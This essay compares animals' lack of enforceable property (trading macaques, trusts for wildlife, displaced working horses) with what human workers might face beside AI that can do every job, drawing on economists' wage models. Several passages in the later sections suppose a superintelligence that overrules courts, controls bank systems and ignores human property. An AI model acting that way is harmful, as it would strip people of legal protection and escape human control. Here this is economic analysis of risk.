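People can keep hunting honey with honeyguides even when the honey isn't important to their diet. Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues (2025), in *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini*, interviewed 83 honey-hunters and beekeepers and found that hunting with the birds is still common there, mostly as a pastime for boys who herd cattle. The birds still benefit, but the partnership could disappear if the boys took up other pastimes.

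A honeyguide that loses a human partner gets less wax, but it can still eat insects. Dolphins can fare much worse, because the methods that replace cooperative fishing may kill them. On the Ayeyarwady river in Myanmar, Irrawaddy dolphins work with net fishers. Other people there fish illegally with electricity, which appears to have depleted the fish and contributed to the dolphins' decline. These illegal fishers' aggression also discourages the traditional fishers. At Torres in Brazil, only two dolphins were still cooperating when illegal fishing killed one of them.

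Van der Wal and colleagues mostly blame outsiders for the partnerships that have already ended. Dolphins at Moreton Bay in Australia reportedly stopped working with people after European settlers deliberately killed a dolphin. Indigenous people and wolves seem to have hunted bison together on the Great Plains of North America, until settlers killed the wolves and the bison and killed or drove out the people. Good relations with one group of humans did not protect the animals from another group that had no use for them.

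The reviewers suggest paying people to keep the surviving partnerships going, for example through a higher price for fish caught with dolphins, but they note that the money could attract newcomers who treat the animals badly. Humans would be preserving the partnerships because they value them for their own sake, even though they were no longer the cheapest way to get fish.

### Machines that interpret animal sounds

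Better translation might allow people to offer animals more than a share of one meal. So far, much of the work is sorting sounds. At Laguna, software separates the clicks that dolphins use to find their way from the ones they make when closing in on a fish. Researchers can use this to work out what a dolphin is doing, but that isn't the same as translating a message.

In April 2025, Google announced DolphinGemma, an AI model trained on recordings of wild Atlantic spotted dolphins in the Bahamas. It predicts which sound is likely to come next in a sequence, as a language model does with text. This can reveal patterns in the sounds, but not what they mean. The researchers who made the recordings also have an underwater device that plays invented whistles, each standing for an object dolphins like to play with, such as seagrass or a scarf. They hoped dolphins would copy a whistle to request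 the object. Trade needs such requests, but it also needs an exchange, and the researchers didn't plan to ask the dolphins for anything in return.

Spottiswoode and colleagues had already come closer to making an offer, without using AI. They played a recording through a loudspeaker to invite honeyguides to lead them to a bees' nest, and the hunters with them could open the nest and leave the wax for the bird. The same recording would work just as well for someone who meant to burn the wax, because a honeyguide finds out whether it will get any only after it has led people to the bees.

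## Monkeys that barter, and plans to let animals own property

Honeyguides and dolphins lead people to food that people would have struggled to find. The long-tailed macaques around the Uluwatu temple in Bali instead take visitors' belongings and return them in exchange for food. A monkey snatches an object such as glasses or a flip-flop, moves away and waits. Someone, usually one of the temple staff, offers food, and if the monkey likes the offer, it gives the object back. Nobody knows how this began, but the monkeys have probably been doing it for at least 30 years.

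If monkeys can haggle without language, a lack of language can't be the only thing that keeps animals from trading. Animals may also lack a practice of ownership, in which each leaves the others' belongings alone even when the owner is away.

### Ransom at Uluwatu

Leca, Gunst and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours*, filmed the monkeys on 273 days in 2015 and 2016, when there were 333 of them. The researchers ranked the stolen objects by value, based on how often people tried to buy each kind back. People tried to buy back only 8% of empty containers, such as plastic bottles and camera bags, but about three-quarters of hats and shoes, 91% of glasses, and 99% of electronic devices and wallets.

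Older monkeys have learned this ranking. The researchers put two objects on a tray, one from the middle of the ranking and one from the top, and let 15 monkeys choose 16 times each. Adults took the more valuable object in 70 of 80 trials, subadults (the monkey equivalent of teenagers) in 68 of 80, and juveniles in 45 of 80, which is close to chance. Juveniles are also less successful at stealing from visitors, succeeding in 39% of their attempts, compared with 69% for adults.

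Adults and subadults waited for more food when they held glasses or a phone than when they held a hat or a shoe, and they more often collected several food items before giving the object up. The staff offered raw eggs, crackers and small bags of fruit, and adults with a valuable object were more likely to refuse their least favorite of these foods. The staff presumably try harder to recover a phone than a hat, so the extra food doesn't prove that the monkeys demand more. The refusals are better evidence of that, but the difference was statistically significant only in adults.

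This is ransom, with the monkey in the position of Hobbes's captor. The visitor is better off trading than losing the phone, but would have been better off still if the monkey had stayed away. The monkey has bargaining power because it holds something it can break or carry off. It may take several rewards before it returns anything, so the staff bear the risk of going first, but 92% of adult monkeys' bartering attempts ended with the object returned undamaged. The exchange can work without a promise because the monkey can't eat a phone and people may refuse to trade for a broken one.

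### Buying from people and trading with each other

Monkeys can also learn to buy food with tokens. In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases*, Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) gave six capuchin monkeys budgets of aluminium discs, which they could trade with either of two experimenters for different foods. When prices or budgets changed, the monkeys adjusted their purchases much as economists would expect a rational buyer to. They also disliked losses, as people do. They preferred an experimenter who showed a small portion and sometimes added to it over one who showed a large portion and sometimes took some away, even when both gave the same amount on average.

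But the discs were no use to the monkeys except as money, so they lost little by giving one up. Responding to prices also doesn't take much sophistication. Chen and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which rats and pigeons, given a limited number of lever presses to exchange for goods, also followed the law of demand. An animal can evidently weigh one good against another without understanding what an agreement is.

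Chimpanzees find it harder to part with food. In *Chimpanzee Autarky* ("autarky" means living without trade), Brosnan, Grady and colleagues (2008) let 14 chimpanzees swap food with a human experimenter. Ten of them received 30 pieces of one food at a time and could exchange each piece for a grape.

| Food in hand | Chose a grape over it when offered both | Swapped it for a grape |
|---|---|---|
| Carrot | 90% | 93% |
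| Cucumber | 83% | 52% |
| Apple | 79% | 2% |

The chimpanzees preferred grapes to apple, but once they had apple they ate it. The other four, which had far more experience of experiments, behaved similarly. They always chose chocolate over sweet potato, yet swapped only 63% of their sweet potato for chocolate.

Brosnan and colleagues suggest that, for a chimpanzee, a small gain isn't worth the risk of handing over food first, because the other side might keep both pieces. The experimenters never cheated, so this would have to be a general wariness. Another possibility is that chimpanzees, like people, value a thing more once they have it. Brosnan (2011), in *Property in Non-human Primates*, describes an experiment in which they tended to keep whichever of two foods they were holding, though they would give up either for a banana. She takes the banana swaps to show that they weren't worried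 about being cheated, but a banana may be worth a bigger risk.

The chimpanzees could be unreliable trading partners themselves. In older experiments that Brosnan describes, the experimenter accepted a piece of food of any size in exchange for a different food. The chimpanzees learned to eat nearly all of what they had and hand back only a tiny morsel or a daub of saliva.

Brosnan and Beran (2009), in *Trading Behavior Between Conspecifics in Chimpanzees, Pan Troglodytes*, tested whether chimpanzees would trade with each other. Three chimpanzees that had learned a symbol language in infancy received tokens marked with the symbols for various foods. In much of the training, the experimenter didn't accept any tokens until each chimpanzee had passed one to its partner. Under this rule, the chimpanzees became good at passing on tokens they couldn't use themselves.

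In the last test, the experimenter dropped the rule. Two of the chimpanzees, Sherman and Lana, each received four tokens, two of which only the other chimpanzee could use. Both could have doubled their food by swapping those tokens. About four-fifths of the time, they handed a token straight to the experimenter, and most of their few trades came in the first of the two sessions.

Brosnan later concluded that chimpanzees can understand trade, but that it is too risky for them without enforcement. The experiment gives only weak support for this conclusion. In an earlier test that included a token useless to both animals, neither Sherman nor Lana reliably chose the token the partner needed, so they may have learned only to get rid of tokens they couldn't use. Two chimpanzees are also a very small sample, and other apes may behave differently. In another token task, *Token transfers among great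 apes* (Pele, Dufour and colleagues) reports 5 transfers between chimpanzees and 4 between gorillas, but 264 between orangutans and 328 between bonobos.

### Things that nobody is holding

Possession means having physical control of a thing. Ownership depends more on other people's restraint, because an owner can leave a thing behind and expect to find it there later.

Long-tailed macaques, the species at Uluwatu, respect possession only in a narrow sense. In an experiment Brosnan describes, dominant macaques left an object alone if a lower-ranking monkey was holding it and could carry it away. They usually took the object if it was tethered to the floor or had a long string trailing from it.

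Kanngiesser, Rossano and colleagues (2020), in *Children, but not great apes, respect ownership*, tested apes when the owner could neither hold on to its food nor fight for it. Two apes in separate rooms each worked to push two wrapped pieces of food onto trays that both could reach. In the main test, one ape then had sole access to the trays for 45 seconds. Across 14 pairs of chimpanzees or bonobos, the apes were about as likely to take their partner's pieces as to leave them. Four-year-old children tested with a similar apparatus respected their partner's share and talked about whose it was.

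The apes took turns at going first. If each took everything when it went first, both would get as much food over several rounds as if they had held back, so they had little to gain from restraint. The children held back anyway, which suggests that people respect property partly out of habit or a sense of fairness, without calculating each time whether they will benefit. An AI that acted only on such calculations would not have this habit.

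Researchers dispute whether any other primate has a rule about property. According to *The emergence of human prosociality*, fear of retaliation is enough to explain why other primates leave each other's food alone. The only experiment it describes on punishment by bystanders found that dominant chimpanzees punished thefts of their own food but did nothing when one chimpanzee took another's. Ravens, by contrast, do attack birds that steal from others, according to Brosnan.

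But bystanders can only help if they see the theft. Brosnan argues that language matters here, because an animal can't tell an absent ally that it has been robbed, or warn others about the thief. Humans can do both, so they can leave a coat on a theatre seat and usually find it there after the interval. Language may therefore matter more for enforcing property than for agreeing on a price. But reporting a theft only helps if someone who hears about it is strong enough to stop the thief.

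### Owning through a trustee

Some people want to give animals property by appointing humans to look after it. In *Animal Property Rights*, the Australian philosopher John Hadley argues that wild animals should have a property right in their territory. He bases this right on their need for habitat, because he doubts that they could earn it on two traditional grounds, working the land and getting there first. A guardian would negotiate for the animals with landholders whose plans put them at risk, as guardians now act for children or people with dementia. CRC Research's *Talk To Their Lawyer* describes how a guardian might persuade a landowner to change, delay or drop a project.

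The law professor Karen Bradshaw would go further and let animals own land outright. Bradshaw (2018), an article also called *Animal Property Rights* that she later developed into a book, proposes trusts that would hold land, water and natural resources for all the animals in an ecosystem, managed by human trustees. The Revelator reports that she sees a precedent in American "pet trust" laws, which let people leave property to a companion animal under a trustee's management. She also argues that some precolonial Indigenous legal systems let animals own property, and that these rights are only dormant because colonial law never explicitly abolished them. If she is right, some animals may have had a legal claim to their land all along, but it has not helped them much.

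Law & Liberty's review *Consider the Bison* complains that Bradshaw's plan creates legal restrictions without giving animals more autonomy. That seems true, but a deer probably cares more about keeping its forest than about autonomy.

In Rwanda, a startup called Tehanu has tried giving animals money. Its founder, Jonathan Ledgard, a former foreign correspondent for *The Economist*, calls the idea "interspecies money". *Money as Memory* (2025), the announcement of a talk by Ledgard, describes a pilot that gave one family of mountain gorillas in Volcanoes National Park digital identities and wallets. Tehanu completed its first transaction in 2024, according to IUCN's *Visit a Future in which Nonhuman Species Participate in the Global Economy*, which describes a session at a 2025 conservation congress with Rwanda's environment ministry as a partner.

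Finextra's *Tehanu completes world's first interspecies money transfer* explains that people use the company's AI model to assess what the gorillas need, and receive mobile payments when they have done the work. Brookings' *Interspecies money is here* argues that such payments give local communities a strong financial reason to protect the animals. That could help the gorillas a lot. But the scheme pays people for conservation and uses software to decide what the gorillas would have wanted. The gorillas don't buy anything themselves, and the scheme doesn't require their agreement.

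### Property by permission

A macaque with stolen sunglasses has more bargaining power than a gorilla with a digital wallet, though the gorilla may be richer. The macaque can refuse a cracker and hold out for an egg. The gorilla wouldn't know if somebody emptied its wallet, and couldn't do anything about it if it did. Hadley's and Bradshaw's schemes have the same weakness. A developer would have to listen to the animals' guardian only because human law required it, and a legislature that wanted the land for houses could change the law without asking any animal. Under all three schemes, human permission would be the animals' only tenure, as Hume put it.

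Property of this kind can still be worth having, just as children's property is. The payments in Rwanda might even create a group of people who would lose income if the gorillas disappeared, and who could complain to the government on the gorillas' behalf.

Most adults also depend on others to protect what they own. A ninety-year-old widow can't defend her house against a gang. She keeps it because the police and the courts would act for her, and because the people who run them need the same protection. If a superintelligence could overrule the police and the courts, or had replaced them, her title deed would give her about as much security as a habitat trust gives the animals it covers.

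She would still have some advantages over the frog. She could notice that her trustee was cheating her, say so in public and hire a lawyer. These steps would help as long as somebody had power over the AI. Humans might also hold things as the macaque holds a phone, such as a secret the AI needed or the controls of a power station that they could wreck before the AI could stop them. This could give them leverage, but only until the AI built replacements.

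People can defend very little of what they own this way. Land is like the object tethered to the macaques' floor, since the owner can't carry it off when someone stronger arrives. A bank balance is even less secure, because it is an entry in a computer system the AI might be running. A superintelligence could have its own reasons to obey the law, and people might then keep their houses and savings for a long time, but they couldn't enforce their claims if those reasons went away.

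## Horses: workers whose labour stopped paying for their feed

Working horses owned nothing, but for centuries people fed and housed them because their work was worth more than their upkeep. That arrangement ended when engines could do the work. Dairy cows live on the same terms, and humans might too if an AI were indifferent to them.

The first engines did horses no harm. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, according to *More than programming?* (2023). Railways took over long journeys in those years, but people and goods still needed horses to get to and from the station. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) puts the peak on farms alone at 26.7 million animals in 1918. By 1960 there were fewer than 3 million.

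Horse numbers fell first in towns. The United States had 3.45 million horses off the farm in 1910 and 380,000 in 1925, a fall of 89%. Armies briefly wanted more horses. The British army had about 25,000 in 1914 and 591,000 by June 1917, plus 213,000 mules, according to the blog richardjohnbr.

England had 3.25 million working horses at the peak in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in Transport Geography's *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. The number of farm horses fell more slowly there too, from about 844,000 in 1901 to 588,000 in 1931, a drop of 30%, according to Vision of Britain's *Generalised Categories for Horses as reported by the Agricultural Census*.

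Farms were slower to change because early tractors couldn't do all of a horse's jobs. They were huge and could plough, but they couldn't work among growing crops. The Farmall of 1924 could, and rubber tyres, which arrived in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. By the early 1940s, most farms no longer needed horses. Even so, 53% of American farms in 1940 had horses or mules and no tractor, and fewer than 5% had a tractor and no horses or mules. Horses were still a common sight, but tractors already supplied about 65% of the pulling power on farms.

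Horses disappeared more gradually than popular accounts suggest. In Olmstead and Rhode's figures, the pulling power of farm animals fell by about 53% between 1930 and 1950, and it took from 1918 to 1960 to fall by nearly 90%. An essay reproduced in Conffab's *Horses* (2025) says instead that engines improved steadily for two centuries, and that 90% of American horses then disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

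### Breeders gave up before farmers did

The sudden change was in breeding. Olmstead and Rhode divide the price of a grown horse by the cost of raising one to the age of three. They are tempted to call this ratio "Dobbin's q", after Tobin's q, the ratio of an asset's market price to its replacement cost. When the ratio is below one, buying a horse costs less than raising one, and breeders lose money. They estimate that a lasting 10% fall in the ratio cut the number of colts, relative to all horses and mules, by roughly 7 to 9%.

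The US horse population fell mostly because horses died and breeders produced too few replacements. By 1931, the US Department of Agriculture was warning that they were producing only about half of the 1.3 million colts needed each year to maintain the population. The average age of the animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935. Slaughter played a smaller part. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6%. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor, partly out of affection.

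Meanwhile, the inflation-adjusted price of a grown horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. Feed prices fell as well, because tractors raised farm output and freed land that had grown oats and hay. *Show Farm Horse or Tractor Expense Is Same*, a newspaper summary of University of Illinois records from 1930 to 1936, reported that the combined cost of labour, horses and machinery per acre of crops was practically the same on horse farms and tractor farms.

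Olmstead and Rhode think that horses remaining as cheap as tractors mostly shows that the market for horses was working, since their price could fall until they were competitive again. In one group of southern states, only 1.3% of farms had tractors in 1925, yet the price of a horse had already halved since 1920 because northern farms and cities were getting rid of theirs. Similarly, a worker may still be as cheap as a machine because his wage has been falling.

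### Better at carting, and still not worth keeping

Clark argues in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that some wage would always have kept every horse in work, but that this wage was "so low that it did not pay for their feed" (quoted in Angry Bear's *Machines Replacing Humans*, 2012).

This can happen to a horse that still has a comparative advantage, as the following example shows. *Horses, tractors and farm equipment*, an Iowa study, gives $90 a year as the typical cost of keeping a horse, about three-quarters of it for feed. If the horse works 100 days a year, that is 90 cents per working day. According to Commercial Motor, a team ploughs an acre a day on land that needs three horses, so one horse's share is a third of an acre. The other numbers in the example are invented.

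Suppose a horse can plough a third of an acre or cart four loads in a day. An early tractor can plough 6 acres or cart 24 loads, and costs $12 a day to run. In the time it takes to cart one load, the tractor could have ploughed a quarter of an acre, but the horse only a twelfth. The horse therefore has a comparative advantage in carting, though it is far slower at both jobs.

Nobody will pay more for carting by horse than by tractor, so the tractor sets the price at 50 cents a load. If a better tractor then does twice as much of both jobs at half the daily cost, the price drops to 12.5 cents.

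| Per working day | Early tractor | Better tractor | Better tractor, feed at half price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the horse's four loads | $2.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Feed | $0.68 | $0.68 | $0.34 |
| Stabling and care | $0.22 | $0.22 | $0.22 |
| Rent someone else would pay for its pasture | $0.15 | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| Left for the owner | $0.95 | −$0.55 | −$0.21 |

The better tractor still gives up a quarter of an acre for each load it carts, so the horse's comparative advantage has not changed. The owner can use it to choose a job for a horse he is keeping anyway, but whether to keep the horse depends on the bottom row. The example also overstates the horse's value, because it leaves out the driver, who would spend all day carting four loads.

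Cheaper feed helps, but not enough, because the other costs of keeping a horse haven't fallen. Those costs include care, which took a lot of farmers' time. By 1944, American farmers were spending about 760 million fewer hours a year looking after draft animals than around 1920.

The table also suggests why breeding stopped so early. A grown horse that earned its owner $10 a year more than its keep would be worth holding on to, but that surplus might never repay the cost of raising a colt to working age. Owners would therefore go on working the horses they had without raising replacements.

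Across the country, feeding horses took a great deal of land. A grown farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. In 1915, feed for horses and mules took up 93 million acres of American cropland, and the animals were then eating roughly a quarter of the harvest. Those on farms also grazed about 80 million acres of pasture. As horses and mules disappeared, farmers used the cropland to grow food and fibre for people and most of the pasture to graze cattle.

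It seems fair to credit Clark, as Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2007) does, with showing that economists had overstated the comparative advantage argument against fears that machines would replace labour.

### Leontief's warning

The Nobel Prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief made the comparison between horses and human workers famous. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) used horses to mock the usual measure of labour productivity, output divided by the number of workers. If tractors replace horses and the harvest stays the same, the horses' productivity by this measure keeps rising until no horses are left.

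In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Leontief (1983) predicted that people's role as the most important factor in production would decline, as the role of farm horses had declined until tractors replaced them all. Edwards (2026), in *Humans could go the way of horses*, points out that the title phrase is a later paraphrase. Leontief reasoned that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions (reprinted in Fabius Maximus, 2015). In a 1982 article, he had already argued that past experience was no longer a reliable guide, because machines were taking over mental work as well as muscle work (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2016).

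American unemployment passed 10% in 1982, which seemed to bear him out, but it was well below that level for most of the next four decades, while computers spread through offices. Edwards reports an estimate by two Goldman Sachs analysts that more than 6 million Americans now work in computer-related occupations that did not exist 30 or 40 years ago. The same analysts expect AI to displace 6 to 7% of jobs and to raise unemployment by about 0.6 percentage points at its peak. But they assume that AI could automate a quarter of working hours, so their forecast doesn't cover an AI that could do nearly all of them.

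Leontief was wrong about the decades that followed, but that doesn't refute the comparison with horses. *More than programming?* notes that an economist in the early 1900s might have predicted that new technology would keep creating jobs for horses, as it had in the past. That forecast would have been right about the steam engine, which replaced horses only at some tasks, but it failed once engines could do the rest. Forty years of rising employment alongside computers are good evidence about machines that do part of people's work, but much weaker evidence about machines that do all of it.

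### What workers have that horses lacked

The tractor displaced people as well as horses. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 American farms needed about 1.7 million fewer workers than they would have with horses. Unlike the horses, those people could move to town and learn another trade, and their ability to learn didn't depend on any law staying in force. But retraining helps only while there is another trade in which a person produces more than they consume, and AGI, meaning AI that can do all or nearly all the work people do, could learn that trade too.

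Tabarrok (2025), who expects human labour to stay valuable, argues in *What About The Horses?* that people can use better tools, while a horse can't drive a tractor. He also argues that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, because they were better at everything by about the same factor, and that AI won't be like that for people. His point about tools is sound, but his point about engines doesn't fit the farm record, since tractors could plough long before they could weed a row of maize or haul a wagon well. Farms kept using horses for such jobs for a few more decades, until engineers built tractors that could do them.

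People also buy things, which may be the most important economic difference between them and horses. The money saved by using tractors and lorries went mostly on things no horse could supply, but people often want things that other people make or do. In *You are not a horse*, Albrecht (2026) argues that human labour would collapse only if every dollar were spent on things no person had a hand in. Even if 85% of spending went to AI, and only 30% of the rest went to human labour, workers would still receive 4.5% of the total.

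This sets too high a threshold for harm. Demand for horses never reached zero either, and a horse was in trouble as soon as it earned less than its keep. Whether 4.5% of spending would feed everybody depends on how large the economy is and what food and land cost by then. The calculation also assumes that humans still do the spending.

Leontief thought the comparison had limits. "Human beings are not horses", he wrote in 1979, because they can reason and, in a democracy, vote. He wanted voters to choose shorter working hours and income support. Horses had to rely on people with a stake in them. The Horse Association of America campaigned against the tractor and blamed it for farm bankruptcies, but many breeders left the business. By the mid-1920s, the number of registered breeding males in six important states was typically less than a third of what it had been ten years earlier. People paid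 to protect gorillas might also stop protecting them if the payments ended.

Voting, owning property and buying things all depend on the law remaining in force, so an AI strong enough to ignore the law could take away all three at once. Of the human advantages described so far, only the ability to learn and use tools would remain, and AGI would make that one the least valuable.

Having children falls somewhere in between. Horse owners decided how many foals to breed, and they bred fewer when prices fell. Human parents decide for themselves and don't expect a child to turn a profit. But they need legal protection for that freedom and enough income to raise a child. A human population that lost either could dwindle as the horse population did, even if nobody was killed.

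### Horses kept for pleasure

Horse numbers have since recovered somewhat. A survey at the start of 1999 counted 5.3 million horses and other equines in the United States, about a fifth of the 1918 farm peak. More than 3.2 million of them were on farms, more than in 1960, and people kept almost all of them for recreation. In Britain, *Changes through the ages* (Austen 2024) puts the total at well under a million, compared with more than three million in late Victorian times, and says people now keep horses purely for leisure and sport.

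A riding horse is safe from competition with the car because its owner wants a horse rather than the cheapest way to travel. In this respect, being liked protects a horse better than being useful. But it protects only as many horses as people enjoy keeping, far fewer than they once needed for work. Most of the farm horses of the 1920s had died long before the recovery, many without leaving a foal.

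## Human workers beside AI that can do every job

An AI that could do every job might still leave some to people if it always had something more valuable to do. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may become better than humans at every task, but he still thinks it possible, perhaps even likely, that most people will have well-paid jobs.

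His reason is that AI needs compute, the computing capacity of chips and data centres, which is limited at any moment. People don't need compute to think. In Smith's example, one unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces only $200. Using the compute to see a patient would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering. The human therefore sees the patient, though the AI is five times better at it, and together they produce $2,200 in the hour.

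Tabarrok argues that an extra person can always free some AI to do the jobs where its lead over people is biggest. He also points out that less skilled workers have competed for centuries with a growing number of people who were better than them at everything, and their incomes still rose. But each of those competitors took about twenty years to raise, and nobody could copy them.

Some readers told Smith that compute would become too cheap for his argument to matter. He replied that a richer society would keep finding new uses for AI, so its opportunity cost would keep rising even as the supply grew. He confused the value of all AI with the value of a little more of it. An AI could presumably match the human doctor's $200 appointment with a fifth of a unit of compute, which costs $400 as long as engineering firms will pay $2,000 for a unit. If compute became so plentiful that the best remaining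 use for another unit was worth $100, the same appointment would cost $20, and the human doctor would have to match that price.

Recent prices support Smith's view, though. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed two economists, Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Phil Trammell of the research group Epoch AI. Trammell offered a pessimistic version of Moore's law, in which the value of a computation halves every 18 months because people run out of good uses for it. Patel noted that this may have stopped, since an H100, a common AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had come out since.

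Smith acknowledges a major caveat. His argument needs a limit on AI that doesn't also limit people. Compute is such a limit, but energy isn't, because people need energy too. If anyone with enough energy could make more compute, starving people to run more AI might be profitable. Smith expects governments to prevent this. He also thinks the problem may never arise, because chip factories are so hard to build that energy may not be the main constraint. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he added that it could be read as a case for laws limiting how much land and energy data centres use. His hopeful case may therefore depend on a government that can restrain the AI or its owners.

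### What it costs to replace a worker

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what people would earn alongside AGI. The example of Freedonia and Sylvania illustrates the main idea. An hour of Sylvanian work saves Freedonia 36 minutes of work if spent on hot dogs, but only 24 if spent on buns. So a Sylvanian earns the most by making hot dogs, and can earn at most what a Freedonian produces in 36 minutes for an hour's work.

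Restrepo measures the saving in compute instead of minutes:

1. AGI can do any job, but each job takes some amount of compute.
2. A person who does the job for an hour therefore frees the compute that AI would have used. Call this amount C.
3. Each freed unit of compute can produce something elsewhere. Call the value of that A.
4. So an hour of the person's work is worth A × C. An employer who had to pay more would use AI.

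People earn the most in the job where replacing them would take the most compute, which isn't necessarily the job they find hardest. Long division, for example, is hard for most people but takes almost no compute.

The wage stays above zero because compute is scarce and always has another use. It also stops growing. In Restrepo's model, once AI can do all the essential work, doubling the compute and the number of workers doubles output, so A settles at a constant. If there are H workers, all alike, and Q units of compute, then

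total output = A × (Q + C × H)

and labour's share of income is C × H divided by (Q + C × H). As Q grows, that share heads towards zero, even though nobody's wage has fallen.

Restrepo's figures give some idea of how small the human share could get. He puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers at about 10^21, so by this measure the computers equal 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Compute therefore looks very scarce today, but he cites an estimate that the total could eventually reach 10^54. Ten billion people, at 10^18 operations a second each, would then supply about one part in 10^26 of the world's computing. An AI may need far less computing than a brain to do a person's job, which would make the human share smaller still.

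### Why people couldn't keep a few trades for themselves

Comparative advantage seems to suggest that AI should take some jobs and leave others entirely to people. Restrepo thinks this fails for "bottleneck work", which the economy needs more and more of to keep growing. His examples include producing food and energy, delivering goods, and defence.

Suppose AI did everything except deliveries. If compute doubled, the factories could make twice as much, but the drivers couldn't carry twice as much. Delivery would get more expensive until it was worth using some compute for that too. In the end AI does at least part of every bottleneck job, and anyone still working in one has to compete with it. Similarly, in the hot-dog example, Freedonia goes on making some of its own hot dogs because Sylvania is too small to supply them all.

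Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing without more of it and without its price rising forever. Restrepo suggests hospitality, arts and crafts, customer support, judging, and perhaps academic economics. People might keep some of these jobs, but they wouldn't get rich from them. These jobs would stay human only because so many people were doing them that the pay was below A × C, too low to be worth the compute.

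Restrepo argues that workers' total earnings would be at least as high as before AGI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and work as they did before. If any group of workers could produce more in that zone than it earned outside, an efficient economy would already have moved it there.

Some workers could still lose a lot. If compute is the limiting factor, AI takes over jobs gradually and people have time to move to other work. If compute is plentiful and only the software is missing, pay for a skill can drop overnight when the software arrives. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, a 2024 paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, describes an extreme case. In Smith's summary, people who can do the last few unautomated tasks earn a large premium until machines learn the final one, and then wages collapse, though not to zero.

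Restrepo concedes that his argument breaks down if production also depends on other limited resources, because the people in the zone without AI would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Land is one such resource, so the Sylvanians can fall back on their own hot dogs only if they keep their land.

### When land runs short

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, puts land into the calculation. He uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

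output = T × L^a × K^b × N^c

*T* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *N* is land. The exponents *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. Because AGI can do any human job, *L* counts people and AI systems together. In a competitive market, a worker earns whatever one more worker would add to output, which in this formula is *a* × output / *L*.

If labour and capital both grow m times and land stays the same, output grows less than m times. Output per worker and the wage both fall by a factor of m^c, where c is land's exponent. The table uses invented exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land.

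| Growth in labour, mostly AI | Wage if capital doesn't grow | Wage if capital grows as fast | Technology gain that would undo the fall when capital keeps up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 40% of before | 79% of before | 1.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 6% | 50% | 2 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.4% | 25% | 4 times |

The last column shows why Barnett thinks wages might well rise for many years after AGI arrives. AI would speed up research, and doubling productivity seems a modest goal for a workforce a thousand times larger. But he doesn't think technology can improve forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more AI would lower wages.

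The table also understates how hard it would be for workers to afford food, because in this formula rents rise as wages fall. If labour grows a thousandfold, a day's wage buys only a thousandth as much land as before. Better technology doesn't change that, because it raises rents and wages by the same proportion. Workers would have to live on the produce of a much smaller plot or find an income other than wages.

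When only humans work, wages can't stay below the subsistence wage for long. This is the lowest wage a worker can live on, and below it people die, labour becomes scarce and pay recovers. AI systems would remove that limit, because they could work for any wage that covered their energy. Barnett guesses that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These odds depend on how fast AI will multiply and when technology will stall, which the formula can't predict.

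Barnett and Restrepo disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Restrepo's main model, compute and human skill are the only scarce things, so another unit of compute is always worth the same A. If the model also includes a resource that nobody can make more of, A falls as compute grows, and the wage falls too. Restrepo thinks AGI would expand the supply of land and energy. That may work for energy for quite a while, but farmland is harder to expand. Data centres and power plants take up space and energy, so Barnett's assumption of a fixed resource seems more realistic in the long run, though nobody knows how long that is. Smith, who wants to limit data centres, is evidently worried about the same thing.

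In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to live very well on investments and government payments after their wages collapse. This prediction assumes that the AI respects people's property and governments.

### A day's work at 2026 prices

A real price helps illustrate Restrepo's ceiling on wages. Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 costs $10 per million tokens it reads and $50 per million it writes, according to the jobs site OrbytJobs. A token is a piece of text a bit shorter than a word. The rest of this example is invented.

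Suppose a freelance analyst charges $320 for a market report that takes a day. To write one, the AI reads two million tokens, which costs $20, and writes 200,000, mostly working notes, which costs $10. The client then spends $20 worth of time checking the result, bringing the total to $50. If the AI always got it right, the client would never pay a person more than that for the report.

Now suppose the AI gets the report right only two times in five. A client who tries it first spends $50 and still has to hire the analyst three times in five. On average, this saves money only if the analyst charges more than $125, because $50 plus three-fifths of $125 is $125. So the AI's mistakes raise the most an analyst can charge and still be hired first from $50 to $125. An analyst who charges $320 still gets the three-fifths of jobs that the AI gets wrong.

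The ceiling could rise or fall from here. If the AI became reliable enough that nobody needed to check its work, and compute became ten times cheaper, the analyst would be competing with a $3 report. In a rich country, $3 doesn't cover a day's food. If Smith is right and better uses for AI make compute ten times more expensive, even a perfectly reliable AI would cost $300 plus the checking, and the analyst could keep charging $320.

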